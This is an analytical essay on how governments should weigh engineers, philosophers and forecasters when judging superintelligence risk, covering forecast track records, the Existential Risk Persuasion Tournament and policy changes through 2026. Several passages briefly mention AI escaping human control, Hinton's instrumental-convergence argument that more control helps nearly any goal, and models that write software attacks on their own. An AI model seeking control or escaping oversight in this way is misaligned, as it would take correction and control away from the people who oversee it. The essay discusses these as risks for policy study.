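The superintelligence debate becomes easier to handle if an official divides it into parts and asks who is good at each.

| Question | Skills that bear on it | What experience of building AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Can people build it? | AI research, neuroscience, philosophy of mind | Knowledge of which methods work and where they fail |
| When? | AI research, forecasting, the economics of computing | A good view of the next few years |
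| What would it aim at? | Machine learning, decision theory, economics, philosophy | Evidence from existing systems, which may not carry over |
| Could people control it? | Computer security, verification, safety engineering | Knowledge of existing safeguards, but no practice against a more capable opponent |
| How bad would failure be? | The study of catastrophes, biology, defence, ethics | Very little |
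| What should a state do now? | Economics, law, public administration | Knowledge of which rules are workable |

The last two questions are also partly political. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired the owners' say in what happened to the sheep, but no knowledge of sheep. The public likewise has a stake in superintelligence whether or not it understands AI. Voters and their representatives should decide how much risk to run on the public's behalf, and neither an engineer nor a philosopher has any special right to settle it.

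An illustrative example shows how much the division can matter. The numbers are invented. A builder of AI systems thinks there is a 0.1 chance that people will build a superintelligent machine this century, a 0.1 chance that such a machine would have harmful goals, and a 0.5 chance that people would fail to contain one that did:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

That is one in 200. An official decides that the builder's experience bears mainly on what people can build, so she keeps only that figure. For the rest she asks an adviser who has spent years studying how machines come to have goals. The adviser puts the chance of harmful goals at 0.4 and happens to agree with the builder about containment:

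0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02

The estimated risk is now one in 50, four times as high as before, and the official has not overruled the builder on any point of engineering. The division can also lower the estimate. If the adviser had said 0.01, the estimated risk would have fallen to one in 2,000.

Combining estimates from different advisers can mislead. The builder may be picturing a program that answers questions and the other adviser a machine that acts in the world on its own, so the combined estimate would describe neither. The figures also depend on one another, since companies that race to build such a machine early may take less care over its goals than companies that build it late. The builder's view of goals also has some value, because training affects what a system ends up doing and builders see that every day. An official who gave both advisers equal weight on goals would use 0.25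 and get a result of one in 80.

### The case for the builders

Practitioners know which mechanisms exist, which helps them notice when an argument relies on something impossible. Smalley made this kind of objection to Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers. Practitioners can also tell whether a striking demonstration is informative, which outsiders often can't.

Collins and Evans describe two crash tests from 1984 that proved less than they appeared to, though it took an expert to see this. In July, Britain's electricity board crashed a speeding train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived in front of television cameras, and the board's chairman said that people who weren't convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Specialists noticed that the test had no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask, and that the flask's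 wagon had no wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the crash worse. In December, American officials deliberately crashed an airliner full of a new fuel that was supposed to prevent fires. It burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Experts pointed out that a steel pylon had accidentally entered one of the engines, and that some passengers could have escaped.

A computer's victory at Go was also a spectacle. A practitioner could explain that Go differs from running a company or a war because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and because a program can play millions of games against itself.

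Being close to the work should also make people more careful. Collins and Evans observe that scientists at the centre of a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing counterarguments, while people further away hear a simpler account and make up their minds sooner. A reader who knows AI only through Bostrom's or Kurzweil's books is among those further away. Collins and Evans also suggest that in science, unlike in art, practitioners may be better judges of the work than critics.

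Arguments with no engineering detail are also hard to check. If someone claims that a superintelligent machine would seek resources but does not say how anyone would build or train it, a critic has no mechanism to examine. Practitioners who heard such claims were entitled to ask for more detail. When Amodei and his colleagues supplied some, other engineers could test the problems they described on real systems.

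Kahneman and Klein also write that engineers typically resist requests to make judgements outside their area. They think clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach people where their competence ends. This restraint would be a reason to listen when an engineer does offer an opinion, but AI practitioners showed it inconsistently at best. Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng both made confident remarks about the next few hundred years, though they had received no feedback on predictions that far ahead.

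### The case against deferring to them

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, points out that research on expertise gives reason to expect poor predictions about the first general AI, partly because forecasters get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, thought they had confirmed this when they found that the dates experts predicted were no different from everyone else's, a result Brooks cited. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The theoretical reason for doubt does not depend on that finding, and it is stronger for questions about a machine's goals than for questions about when general AI will arrive.

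Practitioners also have a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies test the drugs they already expect to work. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason to ask who pays an expert, and several of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence worked for companies with AI to sell.

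A bias is worse when a whole field shares it, because asking more people in the field won't reveal it. Goldman mentions fields that leave out certain viewpoints and fields whose members overstate their evidence to attract funding. AI researchers had a reason to promise progress and, as Nilsson admitted, feared losing respectability if they discussed where that progress might lead.

AI researchers are also a self-selected group. AI Impacts thinks that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, which would make its forecasts too early. People who think AI could kill everyone are presumably less likely to build it, which would lead the field to underestimate the danger. These two effects push an estimate of the total risk in opposite directions, so an official can't correct for them by shifting every answer the same way.

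Finally, a person can understand a technology without knowing how civilisations end. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who warns against assuming that people who understand reactors or AI systems also know how to think about what could wipe out humanity.

These are reasons to trust practitioners less on some questions, but not to trust anyone else more. People who study existential risk for a living also lack feedback, depend on donors who share their concern, and mostly entered the field because they were already worried.

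Officials could learn more from AI engineers by asking them to explain an imagined failure instead of asking for a forecast. Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member takes two minutes to write down why. A minister could ask engineers to imagine that people had lost control of a very capable system and to explain how it happened. The engineers could then use their knowledge of how systems fail without having to predict whether or when people will lose control.

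### What skill in argument can establish

Philosophers can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and they are good at finding unstated premises. Armstrong and Sotala call this perhaps philosophy's greatest contribution to knowledge. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that machines could never match the human mind. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove, called its Gödel sentence. Lucas thought a person could see that such a statement was true and a machine could not.

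Armstrong and Sotala reply that nobody has ever written down a Gödel sentence for a human being, so nobody knows whether people could recognise their own. People are also inconsistent, and cope with it. Lucas had assumed, without saying so, that a real program on a real computer behaves more like an ideal logical system than like a person. That might be true, but it needs a defence. The reply narrows a philosopher's overconfident claim to a question that somebody could investigate, and that an engineer is well placed to answer.

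If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, nobody can count on intelligence alone to bring good goals, and no experiment on the systems of 2014 could have shown that. But the thesis is only about what is possible. The adviser in the example who said 0.4 could not have got that number from the thesis alone. She would also have had to ask the builders for evidence about how people train such machines.

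Philosophers get quick feedback from colleagues when their reasoning is weak, but this mostly tests whether an argument is coherent. A whole seminar can accept a false premise about computers without discovering the error. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* examines well-known claims by computer scientists, including those who founded the field at Dartmouth in 1956, and by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. It concludes that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. On that evidence, an official should prefer an adviser who explains their reasoning, whether engineer or philosopher, to one who only states a conclusion.

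A philosopher can know a technical field without practising it. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert": someone who knows the state of the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. Owen Cotton-Barratt was an expert in this sense when he told MPs what surveys of AI researchers had found. He gave them better information on timing than the engineers who spoke before him, because they had offered only their own impressions.

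### How improbable is improbable enough?

An official who can't decide between her advisers may still be able to act. Price thinks the decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, a principle he sums up as "big bang, low bar". He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that argued against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In a comparison he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courtsrank convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake, so they let some guilty people go. Price thinks the risk of extinction should be treated like a possible heart attack, with the burden of proof on those who want to set it aside.

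To say how low the bar should be, Price turns to aviation. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year:

3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this to one in 10 million and offers it as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. The builder in the example, who thought the danger small, put it at one in 200, which is 50,000 times higher. Even if Price's limit were a thousand times higher, the builder's estimate would still be far above it. So the official has reason to take the risk seriously whichever adviser she believes. Her choice between them matters later, when she decides how much to spend and what to restrict.

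Only an expert who thinks the risk is practically zero, as Bentley did, could bring it below the bar. Price asks whether such experts have allowed for being wrong themselves. The official can make that allowance for them:

total risk = P(expert is right) × risk if right + P(expert is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose an expert puts the risk at one in a billion, but the official thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 100. Her overall estimate is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the chance that he is wrong. To bring that estimate below one in 10 million, she would have to be about 99.999 percent sure of his reasoning. Practitioners' experience of existing systems could not justify that much confidence about machines nobody had built. Price concludes that people should be sceptical of those who are overly dismissive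 of the risk, "even if they have expertise in the field themselves".

The comparison with flying is rough, since an airline runs the same small risk repeatedly and learns from each accident. A more serious problem is that people can imagine any number of catastrophes, and a government can't prepare for them all, so it needs some way to tell which are worth examining. Price's own first rule for new dangers is to listen to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are", but the official still has to work out who the experts are. To show that the worry about AI isn't a fringe one, he points to Stuart Russell and other leading scientists in the field. His case for a low bar therefore rests partly on the authority of practitioners.

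Price's main historical example also favours people who build things. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the shuttle's rubber seals, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100. Price accepts that AI researchers are less directly connected to a future general AI than Boisjoly was to the seals. But builders who warn about their own technology, unlike Brooks or Bostrom, are usually speaking against their own interests, which by Goldman's test makes them easier to believe.

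## How well practitioners, forecasters and futurists predicted AI

In 2016 nobody could yet check most forecasts about AI. By December 2026 people could check enough of them to compare the track records of the practitioners whom governments believed and the futurists whom those practitioners dismissed. Both records cover what machines can do and when, because nobody can yet check forecasts of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

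### Simon and Rutherford

People who build things have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated how soon advances would come. In a lecture in November 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, which took even longer.

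Ernest Rutherford made the opposite mistake when he called power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later, physicists in Chicago ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with protons used far more energy than it released, but he wrongly extended that verdict to methods nobody had thought of yet. Brooks and Ng made a similar mistake when they judged future AI by the limits of the AI of 2014.

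Neither story proves much. People can quote Simon to discredit an optimist or Rutherford to discredit a sceptic, but they remember these forecasts because they were so wrong, and they rarely collect the dull ones that came true. A fair test needs a set of forecasts gathered without regard to how they turned out.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a set of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50 percent chance if the predictor gave one. For phrases like "within thirty years", he used his judgement.

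The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* sensibly concludes from this kind of scatter that many of the individual predictions must be wrong, though the whole collection may still be informative.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two jokes about the field. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions the researchers could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so this claim has little support. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, has more support. Roughly a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern. This pattern doesn't show whether a particular forecast is correct, because someone who always predicts 20 years will be right once, 20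 years before AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that 62 expert predictions looked just like 33 non-expert ones, came from a spreadsheet mistake that Grace found. They had read a column as showing who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had reached a prediction. "Expert authority" meant roughly that someone had relied on an expert's judgement without giving further reasons, so an AI researcher who explained a forecast could count as a non-expert. Five people, including Kurzweil, Good and Brooks, were in both groups.

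When Armstrong recounted by occupation, the groups did differ. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't matter much. But general AI researchers' predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers, so what an official heard about timing could depend on which practitioner she asked.

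The same paper distinguishes "grind" from insight. Project managers are fairly good at predicting how long a lot of hard work will take, but hardly anyone can predict when a new idea will come. The paper's example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. Much of the progress behind such AI systems came from larger models, more data and more computing, so enough grind can apparently produce some of what people used to call insight. A forecaster in 2012 who thought progress depended on a string of human breakthroughs would have overestimated how long it would take.

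### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Narrower forecasts are easier to score. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers, among other things, when AI would manage 32 specific tasks. Each researcher saw only some of the tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. Grace's team asked about the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and added some harder ones in 2023. The table shows the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gave each task a 50 percent chance of being feasible.

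| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2033 or earlier | Not done by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | 2033 or earlier | Not done by early 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | 2033 or earlier | Done by early 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2033 or earlier | Done in about 2023 |
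| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2033 or earlier | Done by late 2025 |
| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Done in 2026, on problems that people chose |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | Done in 2026 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2047 | Not done by December 2026 |

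The 2022 dates for the repeated tasks were on average only a year later than the 2023 ones.

Levermore (2023) marked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and he counted ten. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 90 percent to an event that happens scores 0.01 for it, and someone who gives it 10 percent scores 0.81, so lower scores are better. A person who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which is a little better. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. Moving every date 50 percent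 further away, or much closer, also worsened the score.

Some of his marks are debatable, such as counting the school essay as not yet done three months after ChatGPT came out. Overall, he found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

If someone scored the same forecasts again in December 2026, mathematics would be the biggest miss. The median researcher in Levermore's data gave AI a 10 percent chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 15 years, or by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its system had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2023 respondents had seven more years of evidence, but they still gave even odds of AI solving a famous open problem only by 2050, and AI did it in three years. Besides the Riemann hypothesis,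 AI settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An Anthropic model found the argument and people only checked it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article by Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

The task about publishable theorems is harder to score. The researchers' definition required the machine to come up with the theorems too, but OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 answered problems that people had given the model. Even so, the forecast of 2059 was much too late.

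Officials cared most about the forecast of when machines would beat people at every task, and that date has not yet arrived. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the best public model did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3 percent of a set of paid freelance projects, up from a best score of 2.5 percent in October 2025.

That forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, based on answers that researchers had sent in by early August of that year. ChatGPT came out that November, and by the next autumn the forecast had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 survey also reached more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference. Most researchers seem to have been reacting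 to the same products as everyone else.

The date also depended heavily on who answered the survey and how the question was asked. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74. Neither citations nor seniority made a clear difference, so an official wouldn't have got closer to a consensus by listening only to the most eminent researchers. In 2023, researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a date 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because they didn't know which was more accurate.

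### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared subject experts with skilled forecasters more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts from several fields, including AI, and 80 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions on questions that usually resolve within two years. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams. They could win money for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

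The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The next table shows their long-range forecasts about AI beside shorter-range ones. Only the forecasts in the top two rows have resolved.

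| Forecast made in 2022 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Progress that AI actually made on four tests, average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that general AI exists | 9% | 1% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
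| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong. As support, they cite their finding that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

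The groups were also unrepresentative. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Nobody has checked how much smaller the effect is among specialists.

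The institute could not pay people for being right about 2100, so it paid them for correctly guessing what the other participants would say. People who were better at this tended to give lower estimates of the danger themselves. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives a median extinction risk of 0.088 percent for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent for the top fifth of experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters did well on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small group who had spent years discussing forecasts together, so the result may not show that the best forecasters worry least.

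By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both were far better than educated members of the public. On AI, both groups had expected too little, the superforecasters especially. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, the experts had given the event

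8.6 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 3.7

times as much probability. That is a real point in their favour, though a modest one, since they too had thought it very unlikely.

Specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate questions. The climate specialists' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both fields, specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did, so some of their advantage on AI may have come from optimism about their own subject in a period when optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

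Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend. An official in 2016 who wanted a date would probably have done better with many forecasts and a graph of past progress than with any one witness from any profession.

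In 2025 the institute also announced a panel of experts who will repeatedly make predictions about AI. That should help show whether the same people keep being right, which a single round of questions can't.

### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The futurists also made predictions with specific dates. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Ray Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the best human chess players by about 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He had extended the trend in chess ratings, the method that did well in the tournament. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer, but they still mostly type.

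Kurzweil's most famous prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people won't be able to tell it from a human in conversation. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, a language model told to act human. The judges picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the prediction requires two-hour interviews, so he hasn't formally won, but he was much closer on this question than most of the people who thought he was a crank.

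Bostrom's record is mixed. In a 1998 essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he argued for expecting it in the first third of this century, a forecast that remains open until about 2033. By 2014 he had become more cautious. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, less than two years later. AI researchers have also moved their dates for human-level machines earlier since then, although Bostrom already thought the old ones too early. Officials took him for an excitable futurist, but at that point he was underestimating the pace of progress, as the engineers were.

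Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and probably the best-known pessimist about superintelligence, made the worst forecast of the three. Around 2001 he expected his own small organisation to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. It didn't build one, and the systems that did succeed came from companies with enormous budgets and used methods he hadn't counted on.

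Yudkowsky did better later. In early 2022 he and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, recorded their disagreement about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 percent chance by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8 percent, almost the same as the tournament's experts a few months later. AI did win gold by then, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though both men had thought it unlikely.

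These examples have the same weakness as the stories about Simon and Rutherford, because they are famous predictions by famous people rather than a random sample. They are still enough to show that futurists were not reliably good at predicting dates, as Yudkowsky's first forecast illustrates. But officials who ignored futurists because they thought practitioners knew better about timing were relying on a difference in skill that is hard to find in the record.

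### What the progress since 2016 settles

AI progress is direct evidence about whether superintelligence is feasible and when it might arrive, and most of that evidence counts against dismissing the idea. Peter Bentley was certain that superintelligence would never emerge. Machines can now produce mathematics that the best human mathematicians had failed to produce for decades, using general-purpose methods that can also be used to write software and essays. This doesn't prove that a machine can be superhuman at everything, but anyone as certain as Bentley now has to explain why the progress will stop.

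The more careful official forecasts have held up better. Holdren and Smith thought AI that can do everything a person can was "very unlikely" within 20 years, a period that ends in late 2036. They could still be right, since no such system exists yet. But few people looking at AI in December 2026 would call it "very unlikely" in the next ten years, and a government that had planned around that forecast would have less time than it thought.

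None of this settles whether a superintelligent machine would be a catastrophe. The tournament gives a rough idea of how much of that dispute was ever about timing. After it ended, the institute asked participants to suppose that general AI would exist by 2070, and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 on that assumption. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from about

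2 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 9 times

to

6 ÷ 1 = 6 times

The comparison is rough, because the questions defined extinction slightly differently and only about 20 experts answered. Still, judging by their own answers, both groups should worry more if they learn that general AI is coming sooner, but most of their disagreement should remain. That disagreement was about whether such a machine would have dangerous aims and whether people could stop it.

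Short-run accuracy doesn't help an official choose between them either. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' scores on the resolved questions, which included AI tests and hydrogen prices, and their estimates of long-run danger.

Nor is it much comfort that no catastrophe has happened yet, because hardly anyone in the tournament expected one this early. The AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2030 a 0.02 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.0001 percent. Suppose an official thinks each group equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here at the end of 2030, her confidence in the experts should fall to

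0.9998 ÷ (0.9998 + 0.999999) ≈ 0.49995

or from 50 percent to 49.995 percent.

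## What officials did when leading practitioners changed their minds

Until 2023, officials who deferred to eminent AI researchers set superintelligence aside, as did officials who had studied Bostrom's argument and found it weak. Then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, began to warn that AI could escape human control. The core of Bostrom's argument had hardly changed since his book came out nine years earlier. An official who started taking it seriously only because Hinton did had probably been relying on researchers' opinions all along rather than assessing the argument.

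Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after watching the same AI systems that officials were watching. Both groups may have moved for the same reason, which makes it hard to tell how much officials were deferring to practitioners.

### March to November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 the following March. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter warned about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). Bengio signed it. Hinton did not, but on 1 May he told *The New York Times* that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. He had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

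Hinton gave a reason from his own field. Copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which people can't do. This affects how capable machines can become. To explain why a capable machine might be dangerous, he argued that more control helps with nearly any goal, which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument. Officials who listened to Hinton on this point were hearing Bostrom's argument from a more eminent speaker. Still, by Goldman's standard, Hinton's agreement added some support, because he had evidently thought the argument through.

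On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no argument, so nearly all its force came from the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies.

US senators had begun their hearings two weeks earlier, on 16 May. Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a line Altman had written in 2015 calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. On 25 July the same subcommittee heard Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. Bengio said that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years or a couple of decades off. Russell had been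 making his case since 2014, and now Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was testifying alongside him and agreeing.

The table covers four official statements of that year. None of them cited a test result.

| Official statement | Names it relied on | Argument it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Downing Street's account of Rishi Sunak's meeting with AI company heads, 24 May | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None; it listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed |
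| Ursula von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament, 13 September | "Hundreds" of AI developers, academics and experts | None for extinction; she quoted the one-sentence statement |
| Sunak's speech on AI, 26 October | The same experts, and the technology's developers | Even an unlikely disaster matters if it is serious enough |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | None | The most advanced systems are poorly understood and hard to predict |

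Sunak came closest to admitting deference. He said that some experts thought the danger would never arise, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act "when so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks. He was also reasoning for himself, since his point about severity is much the same as Price's argument for a low bar.

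The pioneers disagreed about the risk, so officials could not decide whom to believe just by trusting pioneers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". Officials who quoted Hinton and Bengio had therefore chosen among equally qualified people, and mostly did not explain their choice.

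### Four other explanations

Deference is only one possible reason for the change in official language. The next table lists four alternatives, with the evidence that would favour each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over deference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT made AI a public concern | Officials act before Hinton and Bengio speak |
| AI became visibly more capable | Policy changes after a new capability, while expert opinion stays much the same |
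| Companies lobbied for rules that suited them | Companies support strict rules when legislators propose them |
| Advocates organised | Officials use the advocates' wording, briefings or staff |

Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, a week before Hinton spoke. The taskforce was first meant to help the country build and adopt AI, and it turned to extreme risks later that year. ChatGPT probably explains why ministers were suddenly so interested in AI, but not why they began to mention extinction. The British government had already accepted the long-term concern as legitimate in 2021.

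The lobbying explanation has some support. At the May hearing, Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models. The reporters O'Brien and Miller write that some experts and smaller competitors worried such rules would help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because only rich companies could afford to comply. In 2024, California's legislature passed a safety bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. Bareis and colleagues write that it proposed mandatory testing and legal liability for large companies. OpenAI opposed the bill, although Altman had signed the centre's statement. This counts against the lobbying explanation, since a company spreading fear to obtain regulation should have welcomed the bill, but it isn't decisive, because OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

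Advocates already had access to a Senate office before Hinton publicly warned about the risk. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The placement doesn't show whether Katz persuaded anyone.

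Later events are better evidence than those of 2023 for deciding between the explanations. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and he and Bengio kept warning about the risk. The American government changed course anyway. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice President J. D. Vance had tried at the previous summit, in Paris, to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasts with Bletchley's focus on safety. If deference to the two men had been the main reason for the earlier policy, it should not have changed while their opinions stayed the same.

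In 2026 a new AI capability changed American policy within months. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces a June executive order and an August framework for reviewing new models to that announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the government also used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, and worked with the company on their security before making them available again. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) pointed to models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". Officials could accept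 all of this without taking a position on superintelligence.

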